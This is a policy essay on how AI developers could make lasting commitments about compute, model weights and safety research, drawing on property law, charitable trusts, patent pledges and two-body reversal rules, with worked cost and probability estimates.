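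*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy, puts the chips' useful life at one to three years. This estimate rests partly on the view of an unnamed Google architect that chips running at 60–70% of capacity would last one or two years, or three at most. It seems too low. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. Even if every failure were permanent, 69% of the chips (0.91⁴) would still work after four years. Goedecke has collected other evidence for longer lives on his blog. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020, and Google says it has eight-year-old chips in constant use. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, but it would be odd for them to say this if most chips failed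 within three years.

A chip may still work but be too old for the job it was meant to do. Epoch AI studied how long chips are used for frontier training, which it defines as training a model that is among the ten largest when published. In a small sample of five recent designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last such model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Because that period starts at release, a company that dedicates chips of a two-year-old design to safety research may be giving its researchers only about two years of frontier training.

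After that the chips can do lighter work, as long as somebody pays to run them. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output would sell for. A foundation that received only chips could find that they still work but that it can't afford to run them. A lasting gift needs to include power, space and money for replacements. The company can complete a gift of chips in a day, but it would have to separately protect its promise to pay for replacements in the future.

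Breakage matters much less than growth. In the example of the 10% stock, growth alone reduces the share to 0.26% after four years, and also losing 9% of the chips each year would reduce it to about 0.18%.

### Why deleting weights is weak

A developer that wants to give up a dangerous model might offer to delete its weights. The strongest commitments are physically impossible to reverse, but deletion meets that standard only if it removes every copy, and the developer may delete only one of many.

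A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Developers save versions during training, send the finished weights to every data centre that serves the model and often make compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. An employee or a hacker may also have taken a copy. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers could steal and use even unpublished models, and that a single copy would be extremely difficult to find because running it takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

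A file's owner can prove that it exists by producing it, but it is harder to prove that no copy exists anywhere. An inspector can fill a drive with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and then read all of it back. This is good evidence that the file is not on that drive, but it doesn't rule out copies on other drives, including any made the week before. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists several facts about hardware and activity that outsiders can check now or could check soon, including the amount of compute, how an operator divides it between training and use, and roughly where it is. An inspector could confirm that a developer's known chips were not running a particular model, which is more useful than a certificate saying that the developer had deleted it.

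Even perfect deletion leaves the training data, the code and the people who know what worked. The developer can train a similar model again, and does so more cheaply each year because researchers find methods that need less computing for the same result. If efficiency improves threefold a year, repeating a $100 million training run costs

$100 million ÷ 3³ ≈ $3.7 million

after three years.

Published estimates of the rate vary. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving about every eight months, or 2.8 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. Over three years,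 the lowest of these rates would cut the cost of the $100 million run to $21 million, and the highest to about $700,000. The studies measured how well models label pictures or predict text, and the ability that led a developer to delete a model might not get cheaper at the same pace.

None of these figures accounts for hardware getting cheaper. If chips kept improving by 49% a year and the developer got the full benefit, the $3.7 million would fall to about $1.1 million.

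By the earlier test, a developer that deletes a model and then changes its mind loses the cost of retraining, which is small from the start. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a $100 million training run would be 0.2% of that. Deletion does cause a delay, because a large training run takes weeks or months. The run also needs many chips, which outsiders may notice. So a promise to delete a model is worth more if the developer also accepts a limit on the compute it could use to train a replacement.

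### Withdrawing a service and publishing weights

A developer that offers a model as a hosted service keeps the weights on chips it controls and sends customers only the answers. It can cut off one customer, block one kind of request or close the whole service within minutes. Outsiders can check that the public service has closed by trying to use it, but they can't tell whether staff are still using the model internally. Closing the service also doesn't undo what people have already done with the model. In an example from Sastry and colleagues, somebody uses a model to design new pathogens and the designs spread widely. They could keep spreading long after the model was offline.

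A developer that has published a model's weights can remove the file from its website and change the licence, but downloaded copies will keep working and anyone who has one can pass it on. Chip controls help only partly. A regulator could find a company that serves millions of users because it needs so much hardware, but Sastry and colleagues concede that controlling compute works less well against small deployments, especially when the weights are easy to get.

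This makes publishing the weights a very strong commitment to keep a model available. A developer that promises researchers permanent access to a hosted model can break the promise next year by raising the price or shutting the model down. If it publishes the weights, neither its later managers nor a buyer of the company can take them back. This permanence is also a reason to delay publication. A developer can host the model for a year, watch how people use it, and then publish the weights, but it cannot publish first and later go back to hosting alone. Outside researchers would lose a year of work on the weights, though the developer can end the delay whenever it likes.

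A promise to withhold weights also loses value as other developers publish theirs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page rates GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest model with published weights on its index of cyber skills, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a developer that withholds a model because of its hacking ability can expect a similarly capable one to be free to download about half a year later, unless other developers also withhold theirs.

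## Irrevocable dedication in property law and its use for compute

A developer cannot take back published weights once others have copies. Land and chips can be reclaimed, so an owner who wants to give them away permanently needs a legal rule that prevents anyone from taking them back. Courts have long applied such rules to land and money, but they have very little experience applying them to anything like a chip.

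### Giving land to the public

In common-law dedication, an owner opens land to the public and loses the power to close it again. The owner must intend the gift and show that intent by a clear act, such as filing a map. This act is only an offer, which the owner can withdraw until the public accepts it or people spend money in reliance on it.

Field worked through these steps in *Grogan v. The Town of Hayward* in 1880. Guillermo Castro wanted to found a town on his land in California, and in 1854 he filed a map with the county that showed streets, numbered blocks and one block marked "Plaza". He sold lots by reference to the map and refused to sell parts of the plaza. He then mortgaged the whole tract, and in 1864 his lenders' claims led to a forced sale. Grogan, whose title came through that sale, kept warehouses on the plaza until they burned down in 1877. The town took over the ground,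 and Grogan sued to get it back.

Field ruled for the town. If Castro had done no more than file the map, he might still have been free to change his mind. He did file a new one in 1856, moving a street 66 feet to give his own house a front yard, but he had made only two sales by then and nobody seems to have objected. Later buyers paid for the right to use the streets and the plaza as well as for their lots, so Castro could not take that right back. It didn't matter that no official had accepted the plaza, since the town had no officials until 1876. The mortgages came after the dedication had become irrevocable, so anyone who bought through them took the plaza subject to the public's right. Grogan's years of occupation didn't help him either, because under California law nobody could gain ownership of a public square by occupying it.

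The U.S. Supreme Court had reached a similar result in 1832 for a riverside common that the founders of Cincinnati set aside in 1789. It held that a dedication needs neither a deed nor a recipient able to take title. The founders had raised the value of the lots around the common by promising to keep it open, and taking it back would have broken faith with the people who bought them.

Owners and towns still litigate whether the public ever accepted an offer of dedication. In *Rose v. Village of Elizabethtown* (1916), the Illinois Supreme Court held that public travel over the land is not enough on its own to show acceptance. It also said that an accepted dedication is irrevocable except by consent. Judges can also change the rule. Tate (2024), in *All for Naught*, argues that Iowa's highest court departed from its own precedents on dedication in 2022 and misunderstood the reasons for them.

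A company that announces on its website that it has reserved some chips for safety research is in Castro's position before he sold any lots. To get closer to his later position, it would have to give outsiders something valuable that depended on the reservation. It might sell universities ten-year contracts for time on those chips, and each university could then sue if the chips became unavailable. But the universities would be relying on contract law, under which courts usually award money instead of ordering the company to provide what it promised. Courts developed common-law dedication for land, and applying it to chips or computing time would be unprecedented.

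### Restrictions that later owners inherit

A landowner who wants to keep a farm from ever becoming a housing estate can use a conservation easement. The owner keeps the farm and may sell it, but gives a charity or public body, called the holder, the right to stop anyone from building there. Under the Wisconsin Statutes (2023), the easement lasts indefinitely unless its terms provide otherwise. The holder must accept the easement and record the acceptance, so later buyers can find it in the land records. The holder can sue to enforce the easement, and so can any third party given that right in its terms.

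A perpetual restriction can outlive whoever has the right to enforce it. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 33, §478. Judicial Actions* therefore lets the state's attorney general enforce an easement if the named enforcers no longer exist, are insolvent or cannot be found. A long-term commitment about compute would need a similar backup, since a small non-profit that agrees to monitor a developer's chips may well close before the developer does.

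A court can still end an easement. Many donors want a federal tax deduction, which requires both the easement and the protection of its conservation purpose to be perpetual. According to an Internal Revenue Service memorandum published by Tax Notes, the purpose still counts as protected if a court ends the easement because unexpected changes have made conservation on that land impossible or impractical. The holder must then spend its share of any sale proceeds on similar work. McLaughlin, in *Internal Revenue Code Section 170(h)*, describes the aim of this requirement as replacing the lost conservation value on the public's behalf.

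Suppose a farm would be worth $10 million without an easement and is worth $6 million with one, so the easement accounts for 40% of the value. Thirty years later a court ends the easement, and the farm sells for $20 million. The easement holder receives 40%, or $8 million, and the owner keeps $12 million. If both values doubled over the thirty years, the farm would also have sold for $12 million with the easement in place, so the owner gains nothing from its end. The rule therefore makes G, the gain from reversal in the earlier test, close to zero. Taxpayers have contested details of the rule in court, but its basic design would suit compute. A company that gets permission to take back reserved chips could be required to pay their full current value to a fund that buys computing for the same purpose.

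Lenders complicate this because an easement in Wisconsin cannot harm an existing interest in the land, such as a mortgage, unless the holder of that interest agrees. Tax Notes' *Partnership Didn't Meet Perpetuity Requirement for Easement Donation* (2017) reports a case in which the owner of a building donated an easement on its façade and obtained agreements meant to give the easement priority over two banks' mortgages. But the deed gave the banks first claim on the proceeds if a court ever ended the easement, and the US Tax Court found that the gift failed the perpetuity test.

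A data centre's owner could try to record a restriction against the land it stands on, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A conservation easement would probably not work, because the statutes that allow them list purposes such as protecting scenery, farmland and historic buildings. The alternative is an ordinary servitude, a restriction or duty that binds whoever owns the land. *Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro, 2024) gives the example of people who keep the northern half of an estate and sell the southern half on condition that nobody hunts there. If the restriction is on record, it also binds the next buyer, who never agreed to it.

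A court might struggle to see how the size of a training run affects the land next door, though it can easily see why a neighbour would want a ban on hunting. A cap on the site's electricity use would be closer to restrictions judges already know, and outsiders could check it more easily. A duty to supply power to somebody else's chips would be harder to impose on later owners, at least outside the United States. D'Onfro points out that only a few countries, notably the United States and Israel, allow wide-ranging servitudes that oblige an owner to do something. Any restriction on AI training attached to a site would be new, and the owner could still move the training elsewhere.

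### Charitable trusts and failed purposes

A charitable trust can hold money, shares or machines as well as land. The donor transfers property to trustees, who legally own it but must use it for a charitable purpose, such as education. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, a donor can revoke a trust unless its terms expressly make it irrevocable. After an irrevocable transfer, the donor can't reclaim the property just because its business needs it.

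A charitable purpose cannot sue, so state attorneys general can take trustees to court, and many states also let the donor do so. Enforcement by attorneys general works best when somebody reports problems to them. If a trust published its accounts and named outside researchers who are entitled to use its chips, those researchers would be better able to notice misuse and would have a reason to report it.

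A charitable purpose can also fail, in which case courts apply cy pres (from the French for "as near as possible") and redirect the property to a similar purpose. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped it. The United States abolished slavery while the courts were still dealing with his will. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the highest court in Massachusetts sent the money to the education and relief of freed people instead of to his relatives. It refused to uphold his gift to the campaign for women's rights, because it did not regard changing the law as a charitable purpose. A trust set up to lobby for AI regulation could face the same objection.

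Cy pres does not let trustees switch to another use just because it is better. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares for the benefit of people in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. A takeover then raised the value of the shares from around $10 million to hundreds of millions. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a California court refused, because the trustees could still do what Buck had asked, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

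That strictness protects a safety trust from managers who claim to have found a more efficient use for its chips. It would also tie the trust to a research method that had turned out to be a dead end, as long as the research remained possible. A donor can reduce this danger by choosing a broad purpose, such as research on preventing harm from AI systems, and listing excluded uses, such as work on the donor's own products. But trustees can stretch a broad purpose more easily than a narrow one.

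### Taking back a harbour

Twelve years after stopping Grogan from reclaiming a town square, Field wrote the opinion that let Illinois take back land under Lake Michigan. The state legislature had granted the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of the lakebed in 1869, including all of Chicago's outer harbour, and repealed the grant in 1873. The railroad argued that it still owned the land because the US Constitution forbids states to undo the obligations of contracts.

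The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the state in 1892. It reasoned that a state holds the land under navigable water in trust for its people, who need it for trade and fishing. The state may give away a parcel for a wharf, or one whose loss would not harm the public's interest in what remains, but it cannot give up control of a whole harbour. "Any grant of the kind is necessarily revocable," the court wrote, though the state might have to pay for improvements the railroad had made. The court relied partly on an Ohio case, in which the legislature had promised to keep a county seat permanently in the town of Canfield if the town met certain conditions. It did, but a later legislature moved the county seat anyway. In the court's view, no legislature could sell "the discretion of its successors".

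This is the public trust doctrine, which protects a public purpose by making a private grant reversible. Castro could not take back the plaza, and the railroad could not keep the harbour, because the public had a right to both. Whether a permanent commitment benefits the public therefore depends on who would end up with control.

Three justices dissented in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). Shiras wrote that a state could convey the land under its waters as fully as any other public land. Lawyers still argue about how far the public trust doctrine extends. *Finding a Constitutional Home for the Public Trust Doctrine* (Ruddy, 2020) describes how states have applied it to beaches, wildlife, air, even downtown areas, and parkland, which in some places a city cannot sell without the state legislature's consent. In 2012 the Supreme Court described the doctrine as a matter of state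 law. *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine* (Blumm and Schaffer, 2015) replies that *Illinois Central* did not rest on state law and that the doctrine limits every government, including the federal one. Several federal courts have rejected that view.

Suppose a state builds a computing centre for university research, and a later legislature hands it to an AI developer for fifty years. Opponents would get little help from the 1892 opinion on Chicago's harbour, because it quotes an earlier judge who said New Jersey held its statehouse under quite a different kind of title from its land under water. A building full of chips bought on the open market looks more like the statehouse. Applying the public trust doctrine to compute would therefore be a new step, and relying on it would be risky. Anyone who wants to prevent such a transfer would do better to ask for a clause in the original statute or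 contract that lets the state take the centre back.

### Why restrictions do not follow chips

American courts have mostly refused to enforce restrictions that pass with a chattel (a movable good) from one owner to the next. In a 1907 case that D'Onfro describes, a medicine maker sold its products on terms that controlled their resale price. A discount reseller who knew about the terms bought some of the products from a druggist and ignored the restriction. A federal appeals court ruled that knowing about the restriction did not bind the reseller, who had never agreed to it. The court added that a promise that would bind later owners of land "will not run with or attach itself to a mere chattel".

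Courts have made exceptions. A California court held a company to an earlier buyer's promise to repackage damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad, because selling them under the Kraft name would have hurt the brand. Blandin (1957), in *Pratte v. Balatsos*, declined to overrule an earlier New Hampshire decision upholding a servitude on a chattel. But *The Availability of Post-Sale Contractual Restrictions in the Wake of Impression Products* (2024) counts that decision among very few of its kind, and says most of the later ones rest on a simple analogy with land.

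According to a review in Jotwell, somebody can own a time-share in a Florida holiday home but not in a Rolex. The main practical reason for the difference is that people who buy a house expect to search the land records, but people who buy a bunch of roses don't want to research its history. D'Onfro imagines a grower who forbids a florist to sell roses in the grower's home state. If the restriction also bound later buyers, brides there would have to worry about the grower taking the roses from their bouquets.

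As with houses, later buyers of AI chips could realistically check for restrictions, because the chips are expensive, carry serial numbers and mostly go to companies with legal departments. In *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, Klerman and Bechtold argue that courts should allow servitudes on goods if registries and new technology can warn later buyers. They also propose fees for registration and renewal, so that restrictions nobody values any more would lapse. A public registry of restricted chips could work this way, but someone would have to keep paying the renewal fees. If the developer funded the body that held the restriction, the developer could escape the restriction by not funding its renewal.

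D'Onfro disagrees and wants courts to keep refusing to enforce such restrictions. She worries about waste and about owners losing control of what they have bought. She writes mainly about consumers but thinks much of her argument also applies between businesses. She also finds that courts have begun to enforce these restrictions without noticing, because they treat the cases as questions of contract alone. For example, the roofing company Tamko prints terms on its shingle wrapping that are meant to bind later buyers of the house, and it keeps winning in court. This trend might help someone who wants to restrict chips, but a commitment meant to last for decades should not depend on it, because a court that considers the property argument could return to the old rule.

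A chipmaker can also restrict how its chips are used through the licence for the software they need. Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for the software that runs its GeForce gaming chips has forbidden most uses in data centres. The restriction also applies to second-hand buyers who use Nvidia's software. Nvidia could not rely on its patents for this, because the Supreme Court held in 2017, in a case about printer cartridges, that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product. A similar licence could forbid training above a certain size, but the chipmaker could drop that clause from the next version.

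The owner of the chips may also have pledged them as collateral for a loan. CoreWeave, a cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. If a company gave away chips like these, the lender would normally keep its claim. Hayward kept its plaza because the dedication came before the mortgages, and a lender whose claim came before the dedication would be in a much stronger position. Loan agreements often also cover equipment the borrower buys later, so the company would need its lenders' written consent for both current and future chips.

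### A trust that owns and replaces the chips

A restriction on how chips are used may not bind later owners, so it is safer for the developer to transfer the chips to a trust whose terms require the trustees to use them for safety research. The developer could then no longer sell the chips or borrow against them. The trustees could still sell them, so the terms would have to require them to spend the proceeds on the same purpose. The trustees should sell old chips while they still have resale value, so the trust's purpose should be to supply computing to researchers rather than to own particular machines.

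The first legal difficulty is who gets to use the chips. A charity cannot exist mainly to benefit its donor, so a trust that supplied computing only to the developer's own safety team might not count as charitable. To avoid this, the trust could serve outside researchers, and perhaps let the developer's staff apply on the same terms if they published their results. The developer could instead set up a non-charitable purpose trust, which some American states allow, but it would then have to appoint someone to enforce the terms in place of the attorney general.

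The trustees also need money for replacement chips, and the amount depends on how much capacity they must maintain. Suppose the trust starts with 10,000 chips, a tenth of the developer's fleet, at an invented price of $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. If that continues, a fifth of the chips need replacing every year, and the trustees only have to maintain their original capacity, they will spend about $98 million over four years. The developer could include that in the original gift.

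Keeping up with the developer is much more expensive. If its fleet grows 2.5 times a year and the trust has to go on holding a tenth as much as the fleet, the cost of new capacity in year t is

10,000 × (2.5ᵗ − 2.5ᵗ⁻¹) × $30,000 ÷ 1.49ᵗ.

This is about $300 million in the first year and $1.4 billion in the fourth. The total over four years is $3.1 billion, about ten times the value of the original gift, even if no chip ever breaks. No developer is likely to pay that in advance. The trust would need a contract requiring the developer to contribute a fixed share of its compute spending each year, and trustees willing to sue if the developer stopped paying.

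The trust also needs somewhere to keep the chips. If they stay in the developer's building, the developer controls the power, cooling and network, and can make the chips useless without taking them. The trustees could instead rent space from an unrelated data-centre company. They might also prefer to own the chips through a separate company that hires engineers and signs electricity contracts. This would be convenient but would not make the arrangement more permanent, because whoever owns the company's shares can usually tell it to sell the chips. The trust would therefore have to own the shares, and the lawyers would have to make sure that the developer's creditors could not claim the chips if the developer became insolvent.

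Charities already run computers for researchers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has offered safety researchers free time on a cluster of chips, but it could end that programme. An irrevocable trust to which an AI developer gives chips and owes replacements would be unprecedented. But its legal elements are familiar, and a court could enforce it without a new doctrine, so it is a better prospect than trying to attach a restriction to the chips themselves.

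### Licences, the public domain and patent pledges

Software needs no trustees, because an owner can give everyone permanent permission to use it. The Apache License 2.0, which OpenAI chose for the gpt-oss models it published in 2025, grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. The word "irrevocable" is important because someone who gives permission for free can often withdraw it. A user who had built a product on the software could also argue, like the lot buyers in Hayward, that the owner had invited them to rely on it.

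An owner who releases software under an open licence can still restrict later versions. In 2023, the software company HashiCorp put new versions of Terraform, its widely used tool for managing cloud computing, under a more restrictive licence. The last open version stayed open, and outside developers used it to start a competing project called OpenTofu. An AI developer could likewise close its next model, but users of the last open one would keep their rights to it.

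An owner can go further and give up copyright altogether. Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences, offers a public-domain dedication called CC0 for this. Some countries do not let authors surrender all their rights, so CC0 includes an irrevocable licence as a fallback. CC0 does not cover patents, so a developer could use it to put the code for a safety technique in the public domain and still sue people for using the technique, if the developer had a patent on it.

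A patent pledge can deal with the change-of-owner problem, which few AI commitments address. In 2014 the carmaker Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its electric-vehicle patents in good faith. Under its published terms, the pledge is irrevocable and binds Tesla's successors, and Tesla will transfer a patent only to a buyer who publicly makes the same promise. The protection is conditional, because Tesla's definition of good faith excludes anyone who challenges one of its patents. An AI developer could follow this precedent and make the same kind of pledge for a method of detecting dangerous behaviour in models.

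Licences can also restrict what people do. Van Houweling's *The New Servitudes* (2008) compares software terms with the old restrictions on land and goods, and Madisonian's *Mobblog on Servitudes* (2008) counts open-source and Creative Commons licences among these new servitudes. Later that year, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that an open-source author can use copyright to enforce a licence's conditions. Some AI developers have put similar restrictions on model weights. The licence for BLOOM, a language model published by an international group of researchers in 2022, bans a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who shares the model to impose the same bans. These terms would be difficult to enforce because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and the developer may never learn who is breaking the terms on a private computer.

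No licence, dedication or pledge of this kind makes an owner keep a service running. If a university has irrevocable permission to use a model but can reach it only through the developer's servers, the developer can still cut off access by switching them off. To prevent this, the university needs a service contract, with money set aside to pay for the chips and staff. Business customers have long used another safeguard, escrow, in which a third party holds a program's source code and releases it if the supplier stops supporting the product. Escrow could also work for model weights if the customer had enough chips to run them. But a developer that keeps its weights private because they would be dangerous in other hands could not safely agree to this.

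## Requiring two bodies to agree to a reversal

Under a two-tier reversal requirement, a commitment ends only if two separate bodies at different levels both agree, so a company that comes to regret a promise cannot end it alone. The lower body is usually the one that made the promise, such as a city council or a company's board. The upper body might be a state legislature, a regulator or an independent foundation.

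A supermajority rule, unlike a two-body requirement, leaves the decision with one body. If five of a company's seven directors must vote to end a safety commitment, a founder who chooses all seven may get five votes as easily as four. A tiered amendment rule makes some clauses harder to change than others. Changing the harder clauses may require a larger majority, a delay or a second body's consent, so a tiered rule can include a two-body requirement. A duty to consult, like the one Anthropic's board owes the company's trustees, is weaker than any of these.

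### Parkland in New York and Massachusetts

A city, town or village in New York cannot sell a park, or use it for something else, without a state law that allows it. Save the Sound's *Parkland Alienation, Part One* (2025) explains that the state's courts have applied the public trust doctrine, which let Illinois take back Chicago's harbour, to municipal parks since the late 1800s. No single statute sets out the procedure. The handbook of the New York State Office of Parks, Recreation and Historic Preservation (2014) lists an environmental review and then a "home rule request", in which the municipality formally asks for a bill. BCEQ (2024), a Bronx environmental group, quotes the handbook's central rule that the legislature must pass the bill and the governor must sign it before the municipality may act.

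Courts have interpreted the requirement broadly. A 2017 opinion by the state's attorney general, summarised in Ezel (2017), cites decisions that required a state law for a highway, a water-treatment plant and any grant of rights that the city could not revoke. The state's highest court required a law for the water plant even though New York City planned to build it under Van Cortlandt Park and restore the surface afterwards.

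The same court has interpreted the legislature's consent narrowly. It stopped a shopping mall from being built on parkland in Queens, holding that a 1961 law allowing the city to build a baseball stadium there did not cover a mall (Sterk, 2017, *In New York*). Once the legislature has clearly agreed, however, a court will not protect the park. In a case reproduced by Leagle, opponents of a building project argued that a playground was still protected parkland, but they lost because a 2017 state law had removed any such protection.

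The legislature agrees to most requests. Parks & Trails New York's *Losing Local Parkland* (2017) counted 23 bills about giving up parkland in that year's session, of which 16, or 70%, passed both houses. The count covers only one session, and the governor could still have vetoed some of the 16. It also leaves out cities that never asked because they expected a refusal, so it probably understates how much the rule protects parks. But a municipality starts by asking its own representatives to introduce the bill, and legislators from elsewhere have little reason to oppose a colleague over a small piece of parkland outside their districts. Large projects also get through, such as the new Yankee Stadium, for which New York City gave up 22 acres of parkland.

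The Massachusetts constitution has a stricter rule. Under Article 97, adopted in 1972, land acquired for conservation cannot go to another use or owner without a law passed by two-thirds of each branch of the legislature, as Bowditch's *Public Lands Preservation Act Aims to Guarantee No Net Loss* (2023) explains. The vote is by roll call, so the public can see how each member voted. A policy of the Massachusetts Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs adds requirements for towns. The town's conservation commission must agree unanimously that the land is surplus, as must its park commission if the land is a park, and two-thirds of the town meeting or city council must vote in favour.

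Even so, ordinary requests seem to succeed. McGregor Law's *Article 97* describes several bills a year, "mostly not controversial", for purposes such as land swaps and leases to local businesses, though this is the law firm's impression rather than a count.

Both states also try to ensure that the public is compensated for lost parkland. For parks funded under a 1986 bond act, the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* require substitute land of equal market value and similar usefulness. A 2022 Massachusetts law goes further. A public body must show that it has no feasible alternative and must normally provide replacement land. If it pays money instead, it must pay at least 110% of the land's market value or its value in use, whichever is greater. A town that wants a free building site therefore gains nothing by taking parkland, even if every legislator would approve. This protection is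 weakened because Massachusetts can waive or modify the replacement requirement, under a procedure set out in the executive office's *Guidance on Public Lands Preservation Act Implementation* (2023).

### Why independence matters more than votes

Suppose that in any given year there is a 0.3 chance that a company's board will want to end its compute commitment. If the board can act alone, the chance that the commitment lasts ten years is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. If a second body must agree, the chance becomes

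(1 − a × b)¹⁰,

where a is the chance that the board wants a reversal in a given year and b is the chance that the second body agrees when the board does. The table shows how much depends on b.

| Who must agree | Chance of reversal each year | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The board alone | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| The board and an independent body that would agree in 20% of years | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.54 |
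| The board and a body that would agree in 20% of years, but only in years when the board also wants a reversal | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| The board and a body that approves 80% of the board's requests | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.06 |
| The board and two such bodies, one after the other | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.19 | 0.12 |

The bodies in the second and third rows are equally strict, since each would agree to a reversal in one year out of five. But the body in the third row responds to the same pressures as the board, which cuts the chance of survival from 0.54 to 0.11. Compliant bodies are a poor substitute for an independent one. If each approved 80% of what reached it, it would take seven to bring the chance of survival back to about 0.52. A supermajority rule on the board alone would have to cut the annual chance of reversal from 0.3 to 0.06 to match one independent body, and it can't do that if the directors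 vote as a block.

New York's legislature approved about 70% of the parkland requests in 2017. If the second body approved reversals at that rate, the company's commitment would have about a 10% chance of lasting ten years. An independent body can still approve nearly everything, so a drafter should look for one with its own reasons to refuse. For example, a reversal would hurt university researchers who use the reserved chips, but not a panel of the company's former executives.

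The calculation assumes the same odds every year. In practice, the odds jump when a competitor releases a stronger model or a government declares an emergency, and such events may sway both bodies at once. The figure of 0.54 is therefore optimistic for any two bodies that react to the same events.

### What constitutions show about enforcement

*Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) studies constitutions that are easy to amend except for a few protected clauses, such as South Africa's. Most amendments there need two-thirds of the National Assembly, but changing the founding values or the amendment rule takes 75% of the Assembly and six of the nine provinces in the second chamber. Dixon and Landau want the most protected tier to contain little more than what competitive elections require. If it contains too much, the whole constitution becomes rigid, and frustrated politicians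 may attack the courts or replace the constitution.

They warn against relying on large majorities, because a drafter can't predict how the parties will divide the seats in later years. Where one party dominates, as in South Africa and for a long time in India, it may win two-thirds of the seats and not need to negotiate with anyone. They also think a second chamber does little to stop abuse if it is used to deferring to the first, which matches the arithmetic above. They see more promise in referendums. Voters in Venezuela in 2007 and Bolivia in 2016 refused to let popular presidents stay on, though Venezuelans abolished term limits in 2009. Delay can also help. In Greece, one parliament proposes an amendment and the next adopts it, so there is an election in between.

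The record of enforcement is mixed, and the wording of the rules explains little of the variation. Colombia's constitution had no clear tiers and let the Constitutional Court review amendments only for procedural errors. Yet in 2010 the court blocked a referendum that would have allowed President Álvaro Uribe to seek a third consecutive term, and he accepted the decision. Ecuador had carefully drafted tiers and a court that had to decide which tier each change belonged in. But President Rafael Correa had gained much control over the judiciary, and the court let him abolish term limits through the easiest procedure.

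Ecuador's court had not stopped the change, but protests then led Correa's party to delay it until after the 2017 election. He therefore had to leave office, and his successor held a referendum that restored the term limits. In Paraguay, the Senate voted in 2017 to allow presidents a second term, although the constitution reserved that decision for a specially elected assembly. The lower house rejected the plan after mass protests and pressure from the United States and the Catholic Church.

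An absolute ban on changing a rule can fail badly. Honduras had forbidden any amendment to its one-term presidential limit. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya proposed a poll on replacing the constitution, his opponents concluded that he wanted to stay in power, and the army removed him in a coup. The Supreme Court ended the limit anyway in 2015.

In these cases, a protected clause held when an independent court was willing to enforce it or when many people noticed the breach and objected. Dixon and Landau think a short, clear clause helps people organise. This is a reason to state an AI commitment in words that employees and journalists can repeat, such as "a tenth of our operations", even if a long annex defines the terms.

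### A proposal for government AI contracts

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, drafted rules that would have made it harder for a company to drop its limits on military and surveillance work. He resigned after Google signed a Pentagon contract that allowed any lawful government use of its Gemini models, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He later published the draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

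The framework has two standards. The first bars the company's AI from systems that select and attack targets unless a human exercises appropriate control over each attack. The second bars it from using bulk data to profile people not already under individual investigation. A review body of seven, mostly AI researchers, would check contracts against these standards but could not block them. If the chief scientist or chief executive overrode one of the body's findings and the body stood by it, the override would be counted in a yearly report to the company's AI staff.

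A standard can be retired only after Congress has passed binding, independently enforced rules on the same subject. The chief scientist and at least five of the seven members must then agree that those rules protect people at least as well as the standard does. Otherwise the standard stays in force indefinitely.

Dissolving the review body is much easier. The company could do it without anyone's agreement after giving the AI staff 30 days' written notice, with its reasons and a list of any unresolved findings of non-compliance. The standards would remain on paper, and could not be formally retired without a review body, but nobody would be checking contracts against them.

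The two consents are also less independent than they look. The chief scientist appoints all seven members and can remove any of them by giving the others a written explanation. A chief scientist with two supporters on the review body could replace three of the remaining members and have the five votes needed. Waiting for terms to expire would take longer, since two of the first members would leave after one year, two after two years and the other three after three years.

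The framework does give the review body one veto. The company would need the review body's approval to remove or change the tools that monitor how governments use the models and can suspend their access. Without those tools, it would have little to base its findings on.

Turner said he only wanted to stop Google from weakening the review body as quietly as it had dropped its 2018 principles, and a month's notice to staff would achieve that. He also limited the delays and gave the sales side two of the seven seats to make the plan easier to accept. Google still did not adopt it. Turner, who writes online as turntrout, reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that two senior policy staff let the proposal "wilt unattended" until Google had signed the deal. In an X post quoted by Fortune (2026), he said Google had affirmed in the deal that it "can't veto usage". An outside veto would have bound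 Google more tightly, but Google would have been even harder to persuade.

### Drafting the reversal clause

To keep the second body independent of the company, several outside institutions could each appoint a member, for long terms that end in different years. If one of seven seats opened each year and nobody could remove a member early, someone who controlled every appointment would still need five years to fill five seats. The company could also pay for the second body's work several years in advance. Turner's framework instead requires the company to give 30 days' notice before cutting the review body's budget below its original level, adjusted for inflation, so the company could defund it after a month.

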